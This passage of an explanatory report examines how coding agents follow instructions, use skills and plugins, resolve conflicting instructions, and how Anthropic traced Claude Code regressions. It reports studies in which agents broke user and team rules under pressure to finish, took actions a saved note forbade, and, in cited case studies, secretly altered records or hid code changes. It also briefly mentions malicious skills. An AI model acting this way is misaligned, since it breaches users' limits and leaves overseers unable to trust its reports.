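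Under this pressure, violations of document rules rose from 32.2% to 43.6%, and violations of user-stated rules rose from 4.7% to 8.5%. In half of the cases where only the pressured agent broke the rule, it did so before the harness had sent it back, so the opening instructions were enough to cause the violation. Violations barely changed when the harness sent a message that didn't tell the agent to continue.

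This result complicates efforts to prevent early stopping, because the usual remedies put much the same pressure on the agent. A developer who tells the migration agent to keep going overnight may get all 40 files converted but also find changes in `billing`. Anthropic's text for Fable 5.1 allows the model to stop for destructive actions and real changes of scope. The wording in the experiment had no such exception, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether adding one would prevent the extra violations.

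Training may also push models to finish tasks. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour working code and completed tasks, which are easy to measure, over respecting a developer's constraints. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems per user message fell, while broken constraints made up a growing share of the remaining problems. This fits their explanation, but the share would also have grown if models had improved faster at writing correct code than at respecting constraints. None of these studies compared models trained with different rewards.

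Jiang and colleagues favour a third explanation, that agents comply too readily with whatever the user has just asked. They connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The explanation fits their experiment well, since the agents kept editing finished code because someone kept asking. More thinking didn't help when they tested GPT-5.5 on one program, as it made substantial edits at all five effort levels.

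But agents don't always give in to the latest message. The session with the animation setting shows that they sometimes take corrections badly, and in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, rules from the user's first message usually held despite later messages. When the user stated the two-signature rule for the grant, Gemma 4 12B still hadn't paid after the harness had sent it back to work six times. Perhaps agents give up their own judgement more easily than a rule from the user. In the refactoring experiment, the only reason not to make another round of edits was the agent's own opinion that the code was good enough.

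### When should an agent depart from an instruction?

Following every instruction would also cause mistakes, because instructions go out of date. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were added.

Instructions can be rules or descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and nothing in the code can make it false. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, which the agent can check against the code. If the description is wrong, it is usually better to follow the code. Claude Code did this more often when the choice involved money or configuration, perhaps because mistakes there can do more damage. In those cases it followed the outdated file less than half the time.

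But a general instruction to follow the existing code can backfire. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Flag the Stale Rule, Then Follow It Anyway* (2026), an AI-written article about both October studies, notes that in a half-finished migration CLAUDE.md may be right and the code out of date. After three conversions in the 40-file migration, 37 files still use the old library. An agent that follows the existing code might then use the old library for a new module, even if CLAUDE.md requires the new one. The developer can avoid this by adding an exception for the choice of database library.

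An agent also has to consider who can lift a rule. The developer can decide to skip the tests after each file but can't give permission to edit `billing`, because another team owns it. In all the scenarios that Lee and colleagues built, the user wants the job finished, but only somebody else, such as an approver or a customer, can waive the rule. So when the shared helper in `billing` causes an error at file 31, the agent should convert whatever doesn't depend on the helper and report the problem, even if the developer would be happy for the agent to fix it.

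In its text for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model that if a request merely seems unwise, it should state its concern in a sentence or two and keep working under stated assumptions. If the user then confirms the request, the model should carry it out in full. This suits a questionable design choice, but an agent should refuse a harmful instruction, such as deleting records that the company has to keep, even if the user confirms it.

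An agent that objects to an instruction should refuse openly. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Even an agent with a sound objection does harm by acting on it in secret, because the user can't respond to a change that nobody has mentioned. If the agent refuses openly, the user can argue with it or give the job to someone else.

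## Why do installed skills and plugins go unused?

A skill affects the work only after several steps. The harness has to find the skill and put its name and description in a list. The model then has to decide from that entry that the skill is relevant, load the full text and follow it. In the 40-file migration, the `db-migration` skill could fail at any of these steps.

| Step | Who does it | Example of a fault |
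|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Harness | The agent runs in the cloud, but the skill is only on the developer's laptop. |
| Listing | Harness | The list is full, so the model sees the name `db-migration` and no description. |
| Choice | Model | The agent converts the files from general knowledge. |
| Loading | Model and harness | The agent plans to use the skill but never opens it. |
| Following | Model | The agent reads the skill but skips the search for leftover calls. |

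The developer sees much the same thing each time, an agent that works as if the skill weren't there.

### Skills the harness doesn't find

According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code loads skills at startup from the user's personal folder, the project, enabled plugins and the organisation's settings. It loads a skill in a subfolder only after the agent reads or edits a file there. In October 2026, rulestack reported in *Why your monorepo's per-package Claude Code skill says 'Unknown skill'* that such a skill loaded when the agent opened a file with Claude Code's Read tool, but not in either of two runs where the agent used the shell command `cat`. Two runs would be weak evidence about a model's habits, but skill loading is done by ordinary software, which should behave the same way each time.

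Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read the personal skills folder on the user's machine or load plugins enabled only in the user's own settings. Anthropic's *Changelog* also records a bug, fixed in version 2.1.251, in which a background session occasionally started without any plugin skills because another Claude Code process was refreshing the plugin marketplace. A developer who saw the skills go unused might have rewritten the plugin's descriptions, even though the model had never received them.

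A formatting error in a skill's header is harder to spot because Claude Code still loads the body, so the skill works when the developer types `/db-migration`. But the model has no description to match against a request, so it is unlikely to choose the skill by itself.

### How many descriptions fit

Skill descriptions take up space in every session, so harnesses limit them. Claude Code gives the whole list 1% of the context window and cuts each description at 1,536 characters. If the list is still too long, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least.

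Anthropic's page doesn't give the total in characters. rulestack's *Cutting 160 Claude Code skill descriptions to 130 characters* reports that the list stopped at 30,000 characters in a November 2026 test using Opus 5.5 and its window of a million tokens. One percent of the window is 10,000 tokens, so the two sources agree if Claude Code allows three characters per token. With the descriptions cut to 130 characters, all 160 skills fit in version 2.1.319, but version 2.1.322 left one out. According to Anthropic's page, that skill should have lost only its description.

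The 160 descriptions would use up to 20,800 characters, which leaves about 9,200 for names and formatting, or roughly 58 per skill. This roughly estimates how many skills a user can install before Claude Code starts to drop descriptions. The last column also assumes three characters per token.

| Length of each description | Skills that fit, 1,000,000-token window | Skills that fit, 200,000-token window |
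|---|---|---|
| 80 characters | 217 | 43 |
| 130 characters | 159 | 31 |
| 250 characters | 97 | 19 |
| 500 characters | 53 | 10 |
| 1,536 characters | 18 | 3 |

Users may not notice when their skill descriptions exceed the shared character limit. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley had 84 skills installed and found by accident that five were reaching the model as names without descriptions. Crosley traced this to the limit and confirmed the cause when the fix reversed the problem. Claude Code had shown no warning, though it does write one to its debug log, which few users read.

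The older behaviour was worse. According to *claude code skills not triggering* (2025), the limit in December 2025 was 15,000 characters. Claude Code left any skills beyond that off the list, and under its system prompt, the model was never to use a skill that wasn't listed.

Dropping the least-used descriptions first makes sense for most skills but disadvantages those meant for rare jobs. Nobody has used `db-migration` yet, so its description would be among the first dropped. The agent would then be less likely to choose the skill, and it would stay near the bottom of the ranking.

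Other harnesses have similar limits. Codex allows skills 2% of the context window, according to *The 2% Ceiling* (Vaughan, 2026), and since version 0.146 it has named the skills it shortens. Vaughan gives the budget as 5,440 characters, but that is 2% of 272,000, which looks like a window size in tokens. The real budget may therefore be 5,440 tokens, or about four times as much text.

In *Skill descriptions are truncated in initial agent context*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user found that the agent received no skill descriptions on a local machine and only 80 characters of each in the cloud. According to a reply, Cursor does this on purpose to keep a large catalogue from crowding out the code and conversation. It shortens the descriptions first, then drops them if the list still doesn't fit. A better model wouldn't fix this, because the harness removes the text before the model receives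 it.

Sometimes a skill goes unused because its author deliberately hid it from the model. With the setting `disable-model-invocation: true`, only the user can start the skill. Claude Code enforces this by removing the skill's description from the model's context and blocking the model's attempts to call it. If a skill with this setting ran unprompted, the cause would be a fault in the harness.

### Skills the model sees but doesn't use

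Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, tested how often an agent uses a skill that it can see. The coding tasks, described in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, required Next.js 16 features too new to be in the model's training data. Vercel supplied the documentation either as a skill or through an 8 KB index in AGENTS.md listing the location of each documentation file.

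| Setup | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

Without the instruction, the agent never invoked the skill in 56% of cases. With it, the agent invoked the skill in more than 95%.

The agent's failure to use the skill doesn't fully explain the poor result. The agent invoked the skill in the other 44% of cases, yet the overall pass rate was no higher than with no documentation. If each use had helped as much as it did when the instruction was present, the pass rate would have been about 65%.

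The test may be too small to tell. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but every pass rate it reports matches a whole number out of 19. With 19 tasks, 53% and 65% would differ by only about two tasks. Vercel also suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because the agent passed the tests in 58% of cases with the skill and 63% without it, but that would be a difference of one task.

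Vercel thinks the index worked because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look something up. But the agent still had to decide to open the documentation files. The index also came with an instruction, missing from the plain skill setup, to prefer the documentation to what the model remembered from training. That instruction could account for part of the gain.

Other tests haven't settled the question. mcp.directory's *CLAUDE.md vs AGENTS.md vs Skills* dates Vercel's post to January 27, 2026, and says that two other tests from around that time, one by the company Augment Code and one academic, point in different directions. In May, Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* compared skills with ordinary documentation and called the answer "more complicated than we expected". All of these tests predate current models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2, so Vercel's 56% is a poor estimate of how often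 today's agents ignore a skill.

### Choosing from a large library

Agents use fewer of the skills they need as the number of installed skills grows. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) took 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies each task with the skills it needs, and added as many as 1,000 irrelevant skills from a public marketplace. Three open-weight models attempted each task three times. In a separate test, the same models had to choose skills from the list without doing the task.

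| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills loaded during the task | Needed skills picked when only choosing | Runs that loaded no skill | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 98.4% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 91.5% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 88.7% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 73.9% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

The models received the full list, so dropped descriptions can't explain this decline. The agents also didn't usually load the wrong skill instead. Even with 1,000 irrelevant skills, they loaded an unneeded one in only about 7% of runs.

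Commercial models had the same problem on a subset of 37 tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of needed skills that the models loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Yet Opus 4.6 solved almost as many tasks (62.2%, down from 64.9%), so a team that looked only at finished work would hardly notice that the agent was loading far fewer of the skills it needed.

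To find the cause, Liu and colleagues took ten of the tasks and replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and locations with placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that agents loaded rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, close to the 73.5% they loaded with no extra skills, so the length of the list did little harm by itself. Replacing only the descriptions worked about as well, though the researchers ran this test only once per task and model.

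Their explanation is that each description acts as a small conditional instruction ("use this when…") that the model has to track while it works. This fits the finding that models did much better when choosing skills was their only task. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control program, opened only the first, and failed the task.

The added skills didn't duplicate the needed ones, so this experiment is weak evidence about libraries full of similar skills. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) estimates that the GPT models it tested could handle roughly 50 to 100 skills, and recommends writing distinctive descriptions and grouping skills that are easy to confuse. It used synthetic libraries and measured only which skill the model chose. The limit probably depends on the model and on how similar the skills are, since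 the models Liu and colleagues tested still picked 73.9% of the needed skills from a list of more than 1,000.

*The Router Within* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of skills. The decline was steeper in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the share of needed skills that agents loaded fell by 15 points between 10 and 100 irrelevant skills, and by 26 points between 100 and 1,000.

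Some skills may be impossible to tell apart by the names and descriptions in the list. Two skills could both be described as "migrates database code" and differ only in their full instructions, which the model can't see until it loads one. *SkillRouter* (2026) questions whether names and descriptions are enough, using a pool of about 80,000 skills. It proposes choosing skills with a separate program, which can read the full text of every skill before the agent starts.

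### Which remedy suits which fault?

Rewriting the description is the easiest fix. Anthropic advises putting the main use first and including words that users would naturally say. For `db-migration`, "Use when moving code from the old database library to the new one" is much clearer than "Team conventions for data access", and it is short enough to stay intact if descriptions are cut to 80 characters.

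The blog post *Claude Code's 17 Official Skills* reports that Anthropic's own tool for writing skills recommends slightly "pushy" descriptions because Claude uses skills too rarely. The post adds that Claude consults a skill only for tasks it can't easily handle without one, so a simple request to read a PDF won't trigger a PDF skill, however good the description. Pushy descriptions may also stop working if every skill author writes them, because each one adds another instruction for the model to track.

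Typing `/db-migration` at the start of the job is more reliable because it doesn't leave the choice to the model. It works even if the description is missing, but the developer has to know that the skill exists. For jobs that start with nobody present, the developer can add a line to CLAUDE.md that names the skill and explains when to use it. Vercel's results suggest that this works well with one skill, though the wording mattered. In one task, an agent made a required change to the project's settings when told to explore the project first, but missed it when told that it "MUST" invoke the skill.

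A general reminder to consider skills helps less. On the ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills, agents loaded 44.6% of the needed skills with the reminder, up from 18.6% without it.

Even a loaded skill may have no effect. Anthropic says that when a skill seems to stop working after the first response, its text is usually still in the context and the model is using other approaches. The skill may also contradict another instruction. A hook is safer for a step that must happen, such as the search for leftover calls.

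Removing unused skills leaves more room in the list and gives the model fewer descriptions to consider. Claude Code's `/doctor` command shows how much context unused skills and plugins take up. Users can then turn off a skill or list it by name only, but they have to manage plugin skills in the separate `/plugin` menu. They can also raise the list's budget, which brings back missing descriptions. But if Liu and colleagues are right about the cause, restoring descriptions of irrelevant skills could make the agent less likely to load the skills it needs, so removing skills is the better first step.

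A company that needs hundreds of skills can have a separate model pick a few before the agent starts. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, showing the agent at most five preselected ones raised the share of needed skills it loaded from 27.4% to 62.0%, and the share of tasks solved from 38.6% to 51.6%. It also cut the average run from about 1.97 million tokens to 547,000. But the selection happens only once, so if the migration runs into an unexpected problem at file 30, the skill for that problem may not be among the five.

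Knowledge that applies to most of the work belongs in the instruction file, where the agent doesn't have to decide to load it. Vercel recommends this for general knowledge of a framework, and recommends skills for specific jobs that a user starts, such as an upgrade. In the migration, the new library returns dates as text, which could matter in any file, so that fact should go in CLAUDE.md. The conversion steps and the search script can stay in the skill, because moving everything would make the instruction file too long. Vercel avoided this problem by compressing its index from 40 KB to 8 KB and leaving the documentation in separate files.

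The file's name matters too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md since September 2026, but by default only in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. The online shop's project has a CLAUDE.md, so an index like Vercel's would have to go in that file.

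## What happens when a skill or plugin conflicts with other instructions?

A skill can load correctly and still make the work worse, because the agent reads it alongside instructions from several other authors. In the 40-file migration, the `db-migration` skill could conflict with any of these:

| Conflict with | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The developer asks for the new settings file in `config/`, but the skill's template puts it in `src/db/`. |
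| The system prompt | The harness tells the agent to comment as sparsely as the surrounding code does, but the skill wants a comment on every converted call. |
| An instruction file | CLAUDE.md requires tests after every file, but the skill advises one test run at the end. |
| Another skill | `db-migration` wants the agent to save the whole job as one change, but a `git-style` skill wants one change per file. |
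| The model's habits | The model would normally write a script to convert the simple files, but the skill says to convert each one by hand. |
| A safeguard | The skill tells the agent to write out its reasoning before each edit, which can trigger a refusal. |

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a skill conflicted with a user's request. Claude Code, running Haiku 4.5, had to add four workflow files at named paths in `ci/`. Without a skill, it put them there and passed all 16 checks. With a skill for writing such workflows, it put them under `.github/workflows/`, the location in the skill's template, and failed 14 of the 16 checks. The template matched the task so closely that the agent copied the file location too.

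Other conflicts do less damage. Anthropic read transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The conflicting instructions came from the system prompt, skills and users. Anthropic says Claude can generally work out what the user wants, but has to think more carefully first.

### Which instruction should win?

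Claude Code has rules for features that someone has defined in more than one place. Anthropic sets them out in its overview of the product's features. (An MCP server is a program that connects the agent to an outside service.)

| Defined more than once | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md files | Loads them all, and Claude "uses judgment" where they conflict |
| Skills with the same name | Prefers the organisation's, then the user's, then the project's |
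| Subagents with the same name | Prefers the organisation's, then one set on the command line, then the project's, the user's and a plugin's |
| MCP servers with the same name | Prefers local settings, then the project's, then the user's |
| Hooks | Runs every hook that matches the event |

A user's skill overrides a project skill with the same name, but for subagents the project's version takes precedence, so the order is easy to get wrong. A developer who saved a personal skill called `db-migration` for another job would get that one instead of the team's.

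Apart from the rule for CLAUDE.md files, these rules control what Claude Code loads or runs. None of them determines whether a skill's text takes priority over CLAUDE.md or the user's request. In the migration, both testing instructions are in the context, and the model has to choose between them.

Codex has a clearer rule for instruction files. According to OpenAI's *Customization*, files closer to the working directory take precedence, so a rule in the folder for maintenance scripts would override one in the project's main folder. But this doesn't establish where a skill ranks. Codex also ranks text by role, so a skill's authority may depend on how its text reaches the model. If the agent opens the skill with a shell command, the text comes back as a tool result, which models are trained to give less authority than a user's message.

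The skill format doesn't settle which instructions take priority either. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* requires a skill's main file to include a name and a description, but neither states what the skill may override. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source harness OpenCode handles skills in broadly the same way as Codex and Claude Code. This shared process determines when a skill loads, but not which instructions it takes priority over.

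A skill's authority is unclear because the user chose to install it but may not have written or even read it. A developer who types `/db-migration` has asked for that procedure, but if the model picks one of 30 skills in a plugin, the developer has at most approved the plugin. It seems sensible to let such a skill determine how the agent does a job, but not to let it widen the job or override the user's limits. A malicious skill can exploit the user's trust to corrupt every task that uses it.

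### How models choose

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested conflicts between a skill and a saved note about the user. In one of the 52 scenarios, the note gave an old server address for deployments and the skill required a new one. Three open-weight models ran each scenario and followed the skill rather than the note between 28% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of conflict.

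Both extremes came from conflicts over permission, where the skill required an action, such as changing a database, that the note forbade. GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 28% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 97%, so a user who switches models could lose a protection without changing any instructions.

Pandey then added a sentence giving skills "absolute and total precedence" over saved notes. As intended, GPT-OSS-20B followed the skill more often in all four kinds of conflict. The sentence didn't mention permissions, but the model's rate of forbidden actions rose from 28% to 90%. A developer who adds such a line to resolve conflicts over file formats could accidentally remove a safety limit.

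In 89% of runs, the models' output didn't mention the conflict. This figure probably overstates the problem for coding agents, because the runs seem to have ended at the tool call, before a coding agent would write its report. Claude Code, for example, mentioned almost every conflict in the experiment with outdated instruction files.

The position of an instruction also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed and changing where the instructions appeared. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages.

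Laddha and colleagues didn't include skills, but a skill that loads partway through a job would normally arrive in a later message than CLAUDE.md. The Qwen 3 models usually followed the later message, so they might test once at the end just because `db-migration` arrived last. The gpt-oss models followed the earlier and later messages about equally often.

Reordering text is not a dependable fix, though. When Pandey put the skill and the note in the same part of the context, the skill did better in conflicts over facts and procedures if it came second. Laddha and colleagues found the opposite within a single message. The two experiments used different blocks of text, and neither tested a current frontier model.

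### Skills written for earlier models

A skill can also conflict with a model newer than the skill itself. Anthropic warns that skills developed for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work. It suggests removing old instructions where the model does better without them. Users may have to repeat this review often, since Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 has a section for those bringing over skills written for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, both recent models.

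Instructions to show reasoning can cause a refusal. According to Martin, early Claude models could reason only in their visible output, so developers told them to think aloud or brainstorm between special tags. Newer models think separately before they reply, and Anthropic runs safeguards against attempts to extract that thinking. Anthropic says that a skill telling Fable 5 to reproduce its internal reasoning in a reply can trigger these safeguards, causing more requests to fall back to the older Opus 4.8. A harmless line in an old skill could therefore leave a user with a weaker model. Developers who need to see the reasoning can read a summary, which the API returns separately.

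Anthropic followed similar advice when it cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It concluded that it had been constraining Claude too much in the system prompt, its skills and its CLAUDE.md files.

This is only limited support for trimming a user's skills, partly because Anthropic moved some of the text instead of deleting it. Its instructions for code review and verification became separate skills that Claude loads when it needs them, so the evaluations don't show that Claude can do without those instructions.

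The rules Anthropic deleted were also general. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default, and the new one tells it to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. A capable model can see from the code how heavily a project is commented, but it has to be told that the `billing` folder belongs to another team. Anthropic says skills work best when they contain knowledge, opinions or practices particular to a person, team or product.

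Coding scores may not show the harm from deleting a skill's instructions, as with rules lost in compaction. For example, if a skill requires a second person to approve each database change, every test could still pass after that requirement is deleted.

The result is a good reason to remove general advice from a skill, such as "write clean code" or "think step by step", when the user has a recent model, but it gives little reason to remove a team's own facts and limits. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code command `/doctor prompt-audit` checks skills and CLAUDE.md files for outdated or conflicting instructions. The user can then run a typical job with and without the lines it finds.

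### Do skills improve the work?

Skills that experts choose for a task usually help. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without suitable skills. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models probably already know more of the procedures.

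The average gain is likely higher than skills would produce in general, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions. That would favour tasks where skills matter.

Performance fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The worst average drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer passes in 54 runs, so some of these losses could be chance. Li and colleagues read the run records and found that harmful skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced the agent's better default approach, or directed it to a tool it couldn't debug.

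One of the two worst tasks was scheduling exams. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran it with other combinations of model and harness. Without skills, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved it in all three runs, once with a simple search that improved the schedule step by step. The skills recommended integer programming, a more exact but more demanding method, and with them the same agent ran out of time in all three runs. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills. In one run its solver was also cut off, but the model switched to a simpler method that the task allowed.

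Cheng and colleagues found that on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Each condition had only three runs, so chance would produce some of these reversals, but it is a poor explanation for a change from three passes to none.

They also tested skills a user might find in a public marketplace. For 23 tasks, they ranked marketplace skills by relevance and gave agents one skill at a time. The table shows the pass rates.

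| Model and harness | No skill | Skill supplied with the task | Top-ranked marketplace skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

The marketplace skills did worse than the supplied ones every time, and Qwen did worse with them than with no skills at all. A skill can match a task's topic and still leave out most of the work. For example, in a task that involved cleaning up laboratory results, the top-ranked skill could convert medical units only if the agent already knew which units the results were in. Ranking skills by the operations they support raised the top-ranked skill's pass rate by 4 to 6 points.

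Public software skills helped less. Han and colleagues tested 98 of them, each on ten tasks written for it, and loaded the skill explicitly so that the agent couldn't overlook it. Agents passed an average of 76.9% of checks with the skill, compared with 76.6% without it. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no clear effect.

About five of the 98 skills would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so most of those six results are weak evidence. The two largest are more convincing because each effect went in the same direction in all four combinations of model and harness. A skill for a configuration library raised the score by 17.7 points, and one about running tasks concurrently in Python lowered it by 17.0. Han and colleagues also used fairly small or older models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5.

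Adding more skills doesn't necessarily help. In SkillsBench, agents gained 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, but 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Skills with exhaustive documentation added only 0.7. These comparisons involve different tasks, and harder tasks may come with more material. But when Cheng and colleagues kept the skills the same, agents did better when told what to achieve at each stage than when told only the order in which to use the skills. So a developer who needs several skills for one job should explain what each is for.

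Agents that write their own skills before starting a task can do worse than agents with no skills. In SkillsBench, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8 to 12 points lower when they did this, partly because they never found the skills they had written or had written them incorrectly. Anthropic says Fable 5 is good at updating skills, but those updates draw on what the model learns during a task, which gives it a basis for correcting them.

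Evidence on the newest models is still missing. Dong and colleagues plan to test models including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra under three conditions, with no skills, with hand-picked skills, and with a whole installed library. They regard hand-picked skills as an upper bound because someone has already chosen which skills to use. They have published the design but no results, and the benchmark has only four tasks so far, all in science.

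### Clashes between hooks, names and added text

Some conflicts happen in the harness, and the model can't resolve them with better judgement. Claude Code runs all matching hooks, whichever plugin they come from. Suppose one plugin's hook prevents the agent from stopping until the tests pass, and another's blocks the test command because it uses a shared database. Each hook works as intended, but together they leave the agent unable to finish or stop. The developer has to change or switch off one of them.

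Conflicts between skill names are harder to notice. Anthropic says a project skill called `code-review` replaces Claude Code's built-in skill of the same name. A team may want this, but a developer who expects the built-in review will get a different one. Plugin skills avoid this conflict because their names include the plugin's name, as in `/my-plugin:review`. If two folders in a project each have a `deploy` skill, both stay available, and Claude Code instructs the model to use the one whose folder contains the files it's working on.

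A skill's name can also make it run more often. According to Anthropic, if a project has its own skill called `verify` or `simplify`, Claude Code tells the model to run it before each commit (a saved set of changes), except for changes to documentation or tests. In the migration, a team might write a 20-minute `verify` skill meant for releases. If the agent commits after every file, running the skill each time would add about 13 hours.

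For tools, the naming rule covers only MCP servers with the same name. Two plugins could install differently named servers that both search the company's documents, and one server might be out of date. The model would then see both tools and have to choose between them based on their descriptions.

A plugin can also use a hook to add text throughout a session. A 150-token reminder after each of 200 tool calls would take up 30,000 tokens, or 15% of a 200,000-token window. The reminder's content could do more harm than its length. For example, an agent that reads "Check with the user before large changes" 200 times overnight may well stop to ask, even though the instruction makes sense when given once.

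### Fixed procedures or the model's judgement?

Martin argues for leaving more to the model. A fixed procedure is written before anyone has seen the problem, so it can be wrong for it, and newer models can often find a better approach. The exam schedule is a good example, since the recommended method was sound but the agent couldn't carry it out in time.

However, agents still leave out useful steps. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the jobs for the most helpful skill required an established library to manage settings. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill but only 20 of 40 without it, and in many of the other 20 runs they wrote fragile replacements. Another skill led GPT-5.4-mini to install the testing tools in all ten jobs, compared with four without it. The other three combinations of model and harness already installed them in nine or ten jobs, so the same instruction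 gave them no consistent benefit. A prescribed step helps when the model would otherwise skip it, which will happen less often as models improve.

Some users need a fixed procedure however good the model is. A laboratory may have to treat every sample identically so that results are comparable, and a finance team may need two signatures before each payment. An agent that departs from the procedure fails these users even if it reaches the right result faster. Average pass rates rarely measure this kind of failure, because most benchmarks check the final result. Anthropic allows for fixed procedures by advising users not to overconstrain skills "except in highly important areas". It doesn't list those areas, so users have to decide which steps qualify.

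The two positions are easier to reconcile if a skill separates what must happen from how the agent might do it. Cheng and colleagues recommend letting agents adapt a procedure as long as they preserve the task's requirements. Li and colleagues suggest that each skill should say when it applies, what it's likely to cost and what simpler method to use if the main one is too heavy. A revised `db-migration` could read:

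- **Required:** Before reporting the job as done, search for leftover calls to the old library.
- **Required:** Test as often as CLAUDE.md says.
- **Suggested:** Convert the files one at a time. If a script can convert the simple ones safely, use it.

The developer can also specify in CLAUDE.md which source takes precedence. Given Pandey's result, this rule should be narrower than "skills always take precedence". For example, the developer could tell the agent to use the method in a skill, obey prohibitions from the user or the team even when a skill contradicts them, and report any conflict it finds.

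## How are these failures noticed and traced to a cause?

When the migration agent stops at file 23, the developer can't tell from its last message whether the model, a prompt, the harness or a plugin made it stop. The companies that build these agents can also have trouble finding the cause. In spring 2026, Anthropic took about seven weeks to explain why Claude Code had become worse for many users, and none of the causes it found was in the model.

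### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from `high` to `medium` | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| A bug that discarded earlier reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
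| A word limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at `high` that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, `medium` was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change through a dialog in Claude Code. When users complained, it made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic now calls the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

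The bug came from a change meant to save money and time when users resumed idle sessions. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that the reasons for its earlier edits remain available. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires when a session sits idle, and the servers then have to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that work, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. By mistake, the code kept deleting it on every turn for the rest of the session.

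Suppose the developer goes to lunch at file 18 of the migration and comes back 90 minutes later. From then on, each request includes only the agent's most recent block of reasoning. The requests still show that the agent converted the first 18 files one at a time, but not that it rejected a bulk search-and-replace because it broke the dates, so the agent might try one at file 25. Anthropic believes that the repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

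The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. A new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more.

Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these changes made Claude stop early or break instructions, but the first two could have. Its later guide to Fable 5.2 links `medium` effort to early stops, and losing the reasons for a decision is much like what happened in Woolford and Suzuki's compaction experiment.

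### Why tests and staff missed them

Anthropic's tests did detect the cost of lower effort, and the company accepted it. The other two changes got through unnoticed.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated internal experiment also made it hard to reproduce, and a change to how Claude Code displayed thinking hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

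These idle sessions are ordinary for some users, though Anthropic calls them a "corner case". Willison (2026) had 11 open when the account appeared, and estimated spending more time prompting in them than in new sessions. A test suite that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger the bug.

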